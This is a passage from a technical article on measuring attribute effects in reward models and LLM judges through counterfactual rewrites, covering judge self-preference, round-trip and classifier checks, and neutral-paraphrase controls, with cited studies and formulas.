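Language-model judges also favour machine-written text. Laurito and colleagues collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and summaries of 250 film plots. Five language models wrote their own versions, and the same models chose between the human and machine versions, seeing each pair in both orders. Human research assistants also chose, without knowing which version a model had written.

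| Text, and the model that wrote the machine version | Language models chose the machine version | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The human figures are rough, since there were only 13 assistants, six for each kind of text. The machine versions might have been better, though *Reply to Yu et al.* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) points out that experts typically wrote the human product descriptions and abstracts, and the assistants' choices on products don't suggest that GPT-4 wrote better ones. Someone measuring the effect of an attribute doesn't have to settle this, because if a rewrite scores higher for reading better, the extra points don't come from the attribute.

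A more serious problem here is that the models did not rewrite the originals. They worked from a list of the product's features, the body of the paper, or only the film's title and year. A plot summary written from a title may describe different events from the original, and the judges could have been responding to those differences.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) comes closer to a real rewriting experiment. The researchers took 2,245 résumés written by people before generative AI was widely used, and had seven language models produce new versions. The same models then judged them. After controlling for content quality, the researchers estimated the bias towards a model's own version over the human one at 67% to 82% across the major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more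 likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés.

A preference of this size could easily be much larger than the effect of an attribute. In the Bradley–Terry model, a text that wins 89% of comparisons is about 2.1 points ahead, since σ(2.1) is roughly 0.89. An attribute that makes a text win 60% of comparisons is worth only 0.4 points. If a scorer gave rewrites a 2.1-point bonus, the single-rewrite estimate for that attribute would be about 2.5 when the rewriter added it and about −1.7 when the rewriter removed it.

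### When the rewriter and the scorer are related

If GPT-4o rewrites texts for a GPT-4o judge, the judge may favour them because they share its style. Using another company's model as the rewriter helps only if the judge prefers its own text specifically, rather than machine-written text in general.

The experiment by Laurito and colleagues can separate the two, because every model judged every model's text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of its trials with the equation

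yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ.

Here yᵢⱼ is how often judge j chose writer i's text over the human one, μ is the overall level, aᵢ is the appeal of writer i's text to all the judges, bⱼ is judge j's general tendency to choose machine-written text, and eᵢⱼ is noise. The last effect, γ, applies only when the judge and the writer are the same model. It was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so it could well be zero. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same company, also showed no extra preference for each other's text, though one pair is too few to draw a conclusion. But all five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time.

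An own-model effect of five points would very probably have shown up in the data, but one of two or three might not have. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business, but the data are public.

Other experiments have found a stronger preference for text from the judge's own model family. Żatuchin cites two from 2026 in which this preference was between 3.4 and 11.5 points. Xu and colleagues found that the preference of judges for their own text varies by model. DeepSeek-V3 clearly favoured its own résumés over Llama 3.3's and, less strongly, over GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did not consistently favour their own over another model's. Using a rewriter from a different family than the judge is therefore a sensible precaution, and may remove several points of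 bias with some judges. It does not solve the larger problem that the judge is still comparing a human-written text with a machine-written one.

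## Checking a set of rewrites for unwanted changes

An evaluator can find many of these changes before computing any effect. The first step is to have the rewriter undo its own work.

### Rewriting the text back

In the round-trip check, the evaluator rewrites each text to switch the attribute, then rewrites the result to switch it back. If the rewriter changed only the attribute, the final texts should score like the originals. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o switch the sentiment of responses in HH-RLHF, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then switch it back. The reward model ArmoRM gave the twice-rewritten responses a different distribution of scores from the originals, so GPT-4o had changed more than the sentiment.

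The second rewrite should be done in a new session where the model sees only the first rewrite. Otherwise, the model could copy the original. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, take this precaution in a similar test of document editing. One of their tasks is to split an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merge them again. They compare the restored document with the original, rather than comparing scores given to each. After one round trip, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 96.8 out of 100 for restoring the original, while GPT-4o got 45.6. Their edits are much harder than a change of sentiment, so we can't expect the same numbers here, but the choice of rewriter clearly matters.

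It is best to compare scores text by text. For a text y whose attribute value is w, the round-trip change is

d = R(x, Re(Re(x, y, 1 − w), w)) − R(x, y).

The evaluator should average d separately over the texts that started with the attribute and those that started without it. Both terms of d have the same attribute value, so the evaluator can check d while still revising the instruction without seeing the effect being measured.

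Reber and colleagues print ten HH-RLHF examples with their scores, and the average d for these is −0.0057. Most of that comes from one response. The original called bouillabaisse a "great example of a seafood soup", the second rewrite called it a disappointing one, and the score fell from 0.100 to 0.051. The original was labelled negative despite its praise, so the second rewrite was the first version to match that label. The evaluator should fix a wrong label like this before blaming the rewriter.

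For the other nine examples, the typical response's score changed by about 0.006, but the average d is only −0.0008 because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled. Comparing score distributions can also miss such changes, because two distributions can match even when every text's score has changed.

Errors can also cancel within one text. Suppose off-target changes add *a* points to the score in the first rewrite and *b* points in the second. The round trip measures *a* + *b*, but the error in the single-rewrite comparison is *a*. If the rewriter corrects the spelling the first time and has nothing left to correct the second time, *b* is zero and the check measures the full error. If it adds enthusiasm when making a review positive and removes it when making the review negative again, *b* = −*a* and the check misses the error because the sum is zero.

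This happened with the response about a criminal justice degree. GPT-4o's first rewrite reversed a claim, which made the text false. The second rewrite restored the claim, and the score returned to 0.109, almost its original value. Of the ten round trips, this was one of those that ended closest to the original.

If the check fails, the evaluator should read the texts with the largest changes, correct the labels or the instruction, and run the check again. If a shift remains, the plain difference between originals and rewrites is not a trustworthy estimate of the effect and needs one of the corrections in later sections.

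A rewriter that returns every text unchanged would pass a check for unwanted changes, so Laban and colleagues had to confirm separately that their models attempted the edits.

### Whether the attribute changed

The next step is to count how many texts have the attribute before and after rewriting. Wang and colleagues did this for the 17 suspected biases in their study of reward models, using GPT-5 mini to judge whether each was present. At least 91.8% of the rewrites had the attribute for 16 of the biases, but only 77.3% did for the long bullets, whose instruction was contradictory.

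The count before rewriting matters as much. Of the original responses, 29.7% already had long bullets, so rewriting raised the share by only 47.6 percentage points. If the attribute adds τ points to every score and nothing else changes, the evaluator will measure

(share after − share before) × τ = 0.476 τ,

which is less than half the true effect. Dividing the result by 0.476 would correct this, but would also more than double the contribution of any off-target changes. A clearer instruction is safer. Wang and colleagues tested only whether their rewriters could add attributes, so an evaluator who needs to remove one must check that separately.

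A short program can detect some attributes, such as triple spaces or the exact words "Hope this helps!", with practically no errors. Sentiment and helpfulness need a judge, and judges make mistakes. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, had five language models rewrite texts to change their labels, then compared the verdicts of 15 judge models with those of 90 people. For film-review sentiment, people agreed that the label had changed in only 42% to 73% of the rewrites, depending on the rewriter and the prompting method.

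The judges that came closest to the human verdicts were from a different model family than the rewriter and had no extra training on the dataset. Classifiers trained on the dataset were generally the most accurate at labelling ordinary texts, but often did poorly on the rewrites. Even the best judge differed from the human verdicts by 22.78% on average. The human results are not very precise, since each set had only 45 texts and the annotators agreed only moderately. Still, an evaluator should have people label a sample before relying on a judge's count, especially when the same model is both rewriter and judge, as GPT-5 mini was in the study by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy.

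### Agreement between rewriters

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy compared the score differences produced by three rewriters: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. For each pair of rewriters, the differences on the same texts were considerably correlated. For four attributes, the researchers also sorted each rewriter's score differences and plotted them against each other. Most of the points lay reasonably close to the diagonal, so the rewriters produced similar distributions of effects.

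Comparing the three rewriters can reveal a habit that only one of them has. If the test shows no effect with two rewriters and a large effect with the third, the evaluator should read the texts on which they differ most and find what the third is doing. Until that is clear, the evaluator should report the results separately, because averaging them would hide the problem.

It can't reveal a habit that they all have. Suppose rewriter k gives the estimate

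τ + s + uₖ,

where s is an error common to all the rewriters and uₖ is its own. Subtracting one estimate from another removes both τ and s, which leaves only the difference between the rewriters' own errors. The estimates could agree perfectly with s at zero or with s at three points. The correlation across texts is ambiguous for the same reason: the attribute may really matter more in some texts, or all three rewriters may be correcting the same misspelt ones.

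*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often give the same wrong answer to a question, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they have no publicly known connection. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

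Adding more models may help little because their errors can be strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that across 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three rewriters make errors of equal size with correlation ρ, averaging across the rewriters multiplies the typical error by √((1 + 2ρ)/3). With ρ = 0.77, that removes about 8% of the error, compared with 42% if the errors were independent.

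That evidence comes from forecasting, and none of these studies measured the correlation for rewrites. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that revisions by different models moved essays in a common direction, which is direct evidence of a shared tendency in rewriting too. A method that doesn't share this tendency gives a better second opinion. For example, a short program can make the exact counterfactual by inserting triple spaces. If its results match those of the language models, that agreement is much stronger evidence than agreement among the models alone.

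### Grading the edits

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also asked GPT-5 mini to grade each pair from 1 to 10 on how little the rewriter had changed:

| Grade | What the rewrite looks like |
|---|---|
| 10 | Has the attribute, and every change was necessary |
| 8–9 | Has minor extra changes that make the attribute clearer or the text more natural |
| 6–7 | Has one or two small unnecessary changes |
| 4–5 | Has several avoidable changes, with a noticeable effect on something else |
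| 2–3 | Has substantial rephrasing or restructuring |
| 1 | Reads like a different response, or lacks the attribute |

The vast majority of pairs got 9 or 10. These grades help find careless rewrites, but they don't measure the error in the estimate. Correcting a single typo is a small change on this scale, but it might still raise the score by more than the attribute does. The grader may also miss changes that it would have made itself, especially if it is the same model as the rewriter.

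*RewardExplainer*, which trains a model to explain reward models' scores, used similar grades in a test on 50 pairs of responses. The test had two graders and a control with random edits.

| Method | Grader | Adding | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | GPT-5 mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| Plain instruction | GPT-4.1 mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Instruction that quotes the passages to edit | GPT-5 mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
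| Instruction that quotes the passages to edit | GPT-4.1 mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |
| Random edit | GPT-5 mini | 3.17 | 1.82 |
| Random edit | GPT-4.1 mini | 3.33 | 4.21 |

Removing an attribute was harder than adding one, according to both graders. Removal worked better with a method that quoted the passages showing the attribute, but that method also discarded attributes that didn't clearly distinguish the two responses, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. The method is worth trying if removals get low grades.

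The control is weak evidence that a grader detects off-target changes, because a random edit usually fails to add the attribute at all, and the grader can mark it down for that alone. A harder control would be to take good rewrites, correct a few typos or make the tone slightly more formal, and check whether the grades fall.

Even a small edit can change two things at once. In one example from *RewardExplainer*, the attribute is whether the response invites the user to say which kind of wave they mean. The original response ended with an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon, and the rewriter replaced only that question with the invitation. The score rose from −4.156 to −1.688, but some of the gain may come from removing the irrelevant question.

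### Guessing the attribute

In the last check by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, a language model is given original texts and their rewrites and guesses which attribute was changed. A second model rates how close the guess is to the true description, from 1 to 5. The guess was essentially right in the vast majority of cases.

A wrong guess is useful because it shows what else changed. If the guesser thinks that a set of "more helpful" rewrites differs from the originals in length, the evaluator knows to add length to the list of things to keep the same. A correct guess shows only that the intended attribute is the most noticeable difference. The guesser has no reason to mention that the rewriter also removed some line breaks. Many of the attributes in this study, such as a fixed closing phrase, were also easy to spot.

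A stricter version would tell the model the attribute and ask it to list every other difference in each of many pairs. The evaluator can then count how often each difference appears. Even after all four checks, Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the attributes are completely separate from other changes.

### Training a classifier to find the rewrites

Some differences are too slight to notice in any one pair but appear throughout the collection. A classifier trained to tell originals from rewrites can find these.

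If the originals are negative reviews and the rewrites are positive ones, the classifier can tell them apart by recognising sentiment. Comparing the originals with round-trip rewrites, which have been made positive and then negative again, avoids this because both versions of a review then have the same intended sentiment and subject. The evaluator should also keep all versions of a text together when dividing the data into training and test sets. Otherwise, the classifier may learn details of particular reviews.

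An AUC near 50% on the test set means that this classifier could not distinguish the two groups. A stronger one still might, as the small GPT-2 did for Zhao and colleagues. A sensible approach is therefore to start with word counts, whose results are easy to interpret, and then fine-tune a language model. If neither can tell the groups apart, any unwanted changes that are consistent across the collection are probably small.

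The classifier will probably have a high AUC, but the scorer may not be affected by the features that the classifier uses to identify rewrites. The evaluator should therefore find those features and undo them one at a time. If the classifier relies on corrected spelling, for example, the evaluator can put the original typos back into a sample of rewrites and score them again to measure how much the spelling changed the scores.

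The round-trip check has the opposite weakness, because it detects only changes that affect the scorer being tested. If an evaluator plans to use one set of rewrites on several scorers, the classifier test can detect changes that would affect a scorer they haven't tried yet.

### Similarity scores

Many studies report an average similarity between originals and rewrites. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

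cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Texts on the same subject usually get a high value, so this is good for finding rewrites that have gone badly wrong, such as one that answers a question it was supposed to rephrase. It is weak evidence that nothing else changed.

Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, tested whether polite prompts make GPT-4-Turbo write shorter answers. They had the same model rewrite real user prompts to switch their politeness, and took an average cosine similarity of 0.932 as a sign that the prompts were otherwise well preserved. They also dropped pairs whose lengths differed by more than five tokens (words or pieces of words), which left 15,961 pairs. They read 100 of the dropped pairs and found that the larger differences came mainly from the model also correcting grammatical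 errors.

A length limit can't establish Alavi and colleagues' conclusion that the remaining pairs differ only in politeness, because correcting a misspelt word or a wrong verb may change the length by one token or none. The review covered only the pairs they dropped. They got consistent results with all the pairs included, which shows that the limit made little difference, but the rewriter could have corrected grammar in both sets.

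How much would it matter? Their main estimate is that politeness shortens an answer by 14.4 tokens, from an average of nearly 500. In the final set, 79.2% of the original prompts were not polite, so the rewriter usually produced the polite version. If its corrections change the answer's length by c tokens, the estimate contains an error of

0.792c − 0.208c = 0.584c.

A c of about −25 would account for the whole effect. There is no evidence that tidier prompts shorten answers by 25 tokens (about 5%), but a similarity of 0.932 doesn't rule it out. A more useful check is to estimate the effect separately for prompts that began polite and prompts that began impolite, because this error would have opposite signs in the two groups.

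An evaluator who reports similarity should compare it with a baseline, such as the similarity between originals and paraphrases that don't change the attribute, and should look at the lowest values as well as the average. Direct measurements are better where possible. Laban and colleagues found that general similarity measures, including a GPT-5.4 judge, explained at most 25% of the variation in their own measure, which breaks each document into its parts. For example, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g ruins a recipe, but changing it to 0.2 kg makes no difference. A comparable check for film reviews would be to count words, spelling errors, line breaks and exclamation marks in both versions.

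### Making the confounding worse on purpose

The remaining check tests the estimate itself. The evaluator picks a nuisance feature, something besides the attribute that might affect the score, and resamples the original texts so that this feature is increasingly correlated with the attribute. If the attribute's effect is constant, a sound estimate should stay the same.

Reber and colleagues did this with film reviews and a sentiment classifier. The attribute was length and the nuisance feature was sentiment. They sorted the reviews into four groups and built 11 datasets of nearly the same size, three of which are shown here.

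| Long, positive | Short, positive | Long, negative | Short, negative | Share of positive reviews that are long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,287 | 2,287 | 2,287 | 2,287 | 50% |
| 3,430 | 1,143 | 1,143 | 3,430 | 75% |
| 4,574 | 0 | 0 | 4,574 | 100% |

In every dataset, half the reviews are long and half are positive, but the share of long reviews that are positive varies. The evaluator can rewrite and score each text once, then use the stored scores to compute the estimate for every dataset.

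The naive comparison serves as a control. In the first dataset, positive reviews are equally common among the long and short reviews. In the last, every long review is positive and every short one is negative. The naive comparison should therefore change between the two by the number of points that the nuisance feature adds to the score. If it hardly changes, the scorer doesn't respond much to this feature, and the evaluator should test another feature before relying on a steady rewrite-based estimate.

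An estimate based on single rewrites can also change. Suppose the nuisance feature is misspelling, and the rewriter's corrections add c points to the scores of misspelt texts only. In a balanced collection, the errors from adding and removing the attribute cancel if texts with and without it are equally likely to contain typos. If all the misspelt texts have the attribute, the estimate is too low by c/2. The test therefore reveals an error that cancelled in the original data. In the experiments by Reber and colleagues, the double-rewrite estimate varied the least.

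A sound estimate can also change if the true effect isn't constant. The scorer from earlier adds 3 points for a list in instructions and subtracts 1 for a list in conversation. If the kind of answer is the nuisance feature, the true ATT rises from 1 to 3 and the true ATU falls from 1 to −1 as lists become confined to instructions. The true ATE stays at 1 because half of the answers are still instructions, so the ATE is better to watch in this test.

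An estimate can be wrong even if it stays the same across the resampled datasets. For example, suppose the rewriter adds enthusiasm whenever it makes a review positive and removes it whenever it makes one negative. If that enthusiasm raises the score by half a point, the estimate will be half a point too high in every dataset. Resampling reveals only errors that depend on the chosen feature, so the evaluator should repeat it for each feature that the earlier checks flagged. If the estimate changes, the evaluator should correct the rewrites for that feature or report results only for a stated mix of texts.

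### The checks compared

| Check | Failures it catches | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip | Lasting changes that affect this scorer; wrong labels | Changes that the second rewrite reverses; a rewriter that does nothing |
| Attribute presence | Failed edits; originals that already had the attribute | All off-target changes; mistakes by the judge |
| Several rewriters | Habits of one rewriter | Habits that all of them share |
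| Grades for minimal edits | Careless or excessive rewriting | Small changes with a large effect on the score |
| Blind guessing | A side effect more noticeable than the attribute | Less noticeable side effects |
| Classifier | Slight changes that recur across the collection | Whether the scorer responds to them |
| Embedding similarity | Rewrites that change the subject or answer a question | Spelling, grammar, formatting and small factual changes |
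| Induced correlation | Errors that depend on a chosen feature | Errors that are the same in every dataset; features nobody chose |

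## Comparing the effect with that of a neutral rewrite

These checks can't find every off-target change, but the evaluator can measure how much rewriting by itself changes the scorer's output. To do this, the evaluator scores a neutral rewrite, which paraphrases the same text without changing the attribute or the meaning. Yang and colleagues liken this paraphrase to a placebo and test whether editing the attribute changes the output more than paraphrasing does.

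### Making the control

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit does. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase 100 patient descriptions. As the share of tokens changed rose from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. Comparing an edit that swaps two pronouns with a paraphrase that alters a fifth of the text would therefore make the edit look harmless, even if it had an effect.

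They matched the two as follows:

1. Change the attribute. Count the fewest token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the original into the result, and divide by the number of tokens in the original.
2. Ask a language model to paraphrase the original, keeping its meaning and changing the same share of tokens.
3. Measure the share it changed, report this to the model and let it try again, up to 50 times, until the two shares are within half a percentage point.
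4. If no attempt gets that close, keep the closest one that does not exceed the target.

One patient, for example, wrote that their arms sometimes hurt after a sneeze. Swapping the gender replaced one of the post's 58 tokens. The matched paraphrase also replaced one token, changing a "somewhat" intense ache to a "fairly" intense one.

A simpler control puts the same irrelevant sentence, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment," in front of every original. This needs no language model and leaves the original wording intact, but it is not designed to match the size of the edit.

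### Measuring how far the output moved

For a model that chooses between answers, the *flip rate* is the share of texts on which an edit changes the answer. It misses changes in the model's probabilities that leave the answer the same, such as a drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85.

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) does register such changes. Let P be the model's probabilities for the possible answers given the original text, Q its probabilities given the changed text, and M the average of the two. Then

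JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σₖ P(k) log₂(P(k) / M(k)),

and the sum runs over the possible answers. JSD is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 gives a JSD of about 0.021.

Each text then has two divergences, one for the attribute edit and one for the paraphrase. The test statistic is the average of

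Δᵢ = JSD(original, attribute edit) − JSD(original, paraphrase),

and a one-sided paired t-test asks whether this average is further above zero than chance would explain. Pairing helps because almost any change will unsettle the model's answer to some texts. The flip rate gives only one number for the whole collection, so for this Yang and colleagues resampled the texts 1,000 times, keeping each text's two versions together, and counted how often the attribute edit failed to flip more answers than the paraphrase.

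For a reward model, the nearest equivalent to JSD is the absolute change in the score.

### Results on medical questions

Yang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those in which gender was clinically relevant. A gender swap changed 14.9% of answers, and a paraphrase changed 14.1%. If gender mattered no more than wording, a difference at least this large would arise about 27% of the time. The average JSD was also nearly the same, 0.101 for the gender swap and 0.096 for the paraphrase.

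Their abstract gives only this result, but they also tested a version with 70 billion parameters. It changed fewer answers in both conditions, 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, but this time the difference between the conditions was significant (p = 0.038 for the flip rate and 0.016 for JSD). So the larger model showed some sensitivity to gender beyond its sensitivity to wording, amounting to about 1.4 more changed answers per hundred.

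Yang and colleagues also revisited a finding by Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, who reported in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) that changes to the gender and style of medical texts influenced language models' treatment decisions more than those of human experts. The texts had been altered with prompts such as "Please swap the gender in the following text, making no other changes." The new analysis used 100 of the texts, half of them GPT-4's summaries of cancer patients and half health questions from Reddit. It covered four edits: swapping the gender, removing it, adding hedges such as "maybe", and adding expressive language such as exclamations. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no questions about each text: whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed resources such as lab tests.

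With five measures of change, there were 120 tests against the matched paraphrase. After correction for the number of tests, only five were significant, all for expressive language on the smaller model. Since the five measures are calculated from the same answers, these five results amount to two findings, one on managing at home and one on needing a visit. On the question about managing at home, the share of answers that flipped was 17 percentage points higher with expressive language than with the paraphrase.

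Compared with the fixed sentence, however, expressive language flipped 26 points more answers on the smaller model and 10 points more on the larger one. Hedging also flipped more answers than this control in several tests. But these edits typically changed more than half of the tokens, so their size probably explains much of the difference. The gender edits did not exceed either control on any question, which makes the null result for gender more convincing.

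Even an unchanged prompt can get different answers on different runs. When Yang and colleagues compared ten answers to each original with ten answers to its edited version, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model differed by more than this randomness. In 12 of those 14, the effect of the edit did not exceed that of the paraphrase. The two comparisons use different statistics, so the paraphrase may not account for the whole drop from 14 to 2, but repeated sampling clearly can't replace comparison with a paraphrase.

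### Whether the test can detect an effect

The test might have produced so few significant results because it was too weak. To check, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the models "Is this patient male?" The answers flipped 87% of the time on the smaller model and 96% on the larger, and all five measures were significant. When they instead made the patient a year older and asked the same question, only one of the five measures was significant on the smaller model, and barely (p = 0.046). The test can therefore detect a very large effect, and it gives few false alarms on a trivial edit.

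They simulated the effects in between. They started with the *log-odds* of each real answer, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". To imitate general sensitivity to wording, they added random noise to both the attribute edit and the control, and then added further noise to the attribute edit alone as its effect. On the question about visits, with moderate noise, JSD detected the larger effects almost every time, while the flip rate detected them little more often than the 5% expected from false alarms. When there was no effect, the tests gave a false alarm 4.3% of the time on average.

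The flip rate is least informative when nearly all the answers are the same. The smaller model classified 99 of the 100 patients as needing resources, so an edit could affect the model and still rarely change its answer.

These simulations don't show how well the test detects a consistent bias, because the simulated effect raises the log-odds for some texts and lowers them for others, averaging zero. A reward model that reacted to an attribute this way would be sensitive to it, but the average treatment effect would be zero.

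### Testing for a direction

A divergence can also miss an effect that has a direction. Suppose an attribute raises every score by 1 point, while a paraphrase raises half of the scores by 2 and lowers the other half by 2. The attribute raises the average score by 1 point, and the paraphrase leaves it unchanged. But the average absolute change is 1 for the attribute and 2 for the paraphrase, so by that measure the attribute's effect doesn't exceed the control's.

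DiscrimEval, a benchmark that Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023, consists of yes-or-no decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. On 70 of its scenarios, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a "yes" from Llama 3.1 70B by 1.00 on average. Yang and colleagues found that none of the 14 demographic changes they tried had a larger effect than paraphrasing. But they used only undirected tests here, which can't show whether the paraphrases also raised the log-odds by a point or moved them up and down with no consistent direction.

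They did test for direction on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Two Qwen3 models had to say whether each person was a professor or a nurse, and the score was the log-odds of "professor". The regression was

score(gender-swapped text) − score(paraphrase) = β × d + noise,

with d = +1 when the swap made the person female and −1 when it made the person male. Across 4,472 biographies, β was −0.52 for the 8-billion-parameter model and −0.49 for the 32-billion one, with p-values far below 10⁻²⁰. A shift of −0.5 multiplies the odds of "professor" by about 0.6.

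The collection had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. If the swap itself added more points than the paraphrase did, and the excess was the same in both directions, the errors would therefore cancel.

The gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more of the larger model's answers than the paraphrase did. The log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changes an answer. In a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the gender swap no longer flipped significantly more of the smaller model's answers than the paraphrase did (p = 0.093), but the regression still easily detected the bias.

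### Subtracting the neutral effect

The same subtraction works for any scorer with a numeric output, including a reward model. Yang and colleagues don't apply it to reward models, so what follows is derived from the definitions.

Let Ne(x, y) be the neutral rewrite of a response y that has the attribute. The single-rewrite effect for this response is

S = R(x, y) − R(x, Re(x, y, 0)).

Measure the effect of the neutral rewrite in the same direction, as original minus rewrite:

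N = R(x, y) − R(x, Ne(x, y)).

Subtracting N from S cancels the original's score:

S − N = R(x, Ne(x, y)) − R(x, Re(x, y, 0)).

For a response with the attribute, S − N is the score of the neutral rewrite minus the score of the rewrite without the attribute. The rewriter produced both texts, so any change it makes to every text is in both. For a response without the attribute, S and N are both rewrite minus original, so S − N is R(x, Re(x, y, 1)) − R(x, Ne(x, y)). Averaging the first difference over the responses with the attribute estimates the ATT, and averaging the second over the others estimates the ATU.

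Reber and colleagues tested whether starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it should barely do. They added many typos to one review that started with a vowel, and it scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. S is therefore −2.0, as if an opening vowel lowered the score by two points. They made no neutral rewrites, but a later version with correct spelling and an opening vowel also scored −5.6. If a neutral rewrite had produced that version, N would also be −2.0, and S − N would be zero.

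The subtraction is only as good as the match between the two kinds of rewrite. Take the earlier case in which the attribute adds 0.3 points and the rewriter's tidying adds 0.5:

| Points that the neutral rewrite's tidying adds | Estimate from adding the attribute | Estimate from removing it |
|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

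If the estimates from the two directions still differ after the subtraction, the neutral rewrites may be more or less tidy than the other rewrites. The true ATT and ATU can also differ.

Even if the paraphrase makes exactly the same off-target changes as the rewrite, the comparison gives the attribute's effect on tidied text. For the one-line film review, that effect was 1 point, while the effect on the misspelt original was zero. The two effects are equal only if the off-target changes add the same number of points whether or not the attribute is present, an assumption called additivity. Rewriting twice also assumes additivity, but it replaces the paraphrase with a second rewrite that restores the attribute.

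The effect of a neutral rewrite is worth measuring because some tests find a shift in the average score and others don't. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) measured how much ten models preferred stereotyped sentences in eight languages, using reworded English as the control. None of the 30 comparisons between original and machine-reworded English showed a reliable shift in the average score. But when Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large on pain treatment, paraphrasing shifted the average probability of refusing treatment in all 28 comparisons, and 18 of the shifts were significant after correction for multiple tests.

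The evaluator should keep the sign of N when averaging it. As Kumar points out, the absolute value of an average is above zero even when nothing has changed. If the changes in n texts are pure noise with standard deviation σ, their average lies typically

σ√(2 / (πn))

from zero. With Kumar's 360 items and a standard deviation of 0.20, that is 0.008.

### When the control doesn't match

A neutral instruction may change less text than the attribute edit. Yang and colleagues matched 98% of their gender edits to within half a point. But when an edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came that close, and the rest fell short by 27.4 points on average. Because a control that changes too little makes the attribute look more important, this shortfall strengthens the null result for hedging and slightly weakens the positive result for expressive language, though half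 of the expressive-language paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target. Kumar made some of the rewordings by translating English into German and back, which often returned the text unchanged and gave the smallest shifts.

Two rewrites that change the same number of tokens can still make different kinds of changes. A paraphraser limited to replacing one word in fifty will probably pick an ordinary word and leave the typos, while a rewriter asked for a more positive review may correct them all. For the subtraction, correcting the same typos in both rewrites matters more than changing the same number of tokens. The safest approach is to use the same model and prompt for both, changing only the part of the prompt about the attribute.

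Published rewriting prompts differ in what they hold fixed. The paraphrasing prompt in *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, requires the same style and exactly the same meaning but doesn't limit how much of the text may change. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses an attribute edit that makes scientific sentences overstate their evidence, and it requires the same register and a length within a set percentage of the original. An evaluator can put limits like these in the prompts for both the attribute edit and the neutral rewrite, then count the corrected typos and altered line breaks in each set of rewrites.

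Some side effects of a rewrite occur only when it changes the attribute, so a neutral paraphrase won't reproduce them. For example, people write "president" or "Black president" but seldom "White president". In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki and colleagues (2026) suspect that this asymmetry creates apparent bias in tests that compare "Black president" with "White president". A paraphrase that doesn't mention race can't control for how unusual "White president" is, so an effect larger than the control's may still come from something other than the attribute.

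### When the paraphrase isn't neutral

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a small change of wording in a medical text can shift the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. Such changes make an effect harder to detect in their undirected test, because the paraphrase changes the output more than a truly neutral one would. If the paraphrase's effect is instead subtracted, they can make the estimate too high or too low.

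The risk is greatest when the attribute resembles a change the rewriter tends to make anyway. If the attribute is formality, a neutral paraphrase that tidies the text also makes it more formal, so subtracting the paraphrase's effect removes part of the effect of formality. The evaluator should therefore also count how many texts have the attribute before and after the neutral rewrite. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) kept a pair of paraphrases only if both retained the words that marked the demographic group, and this rule rejected most of what the model generated.

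### When the effect doesn't exceed the control

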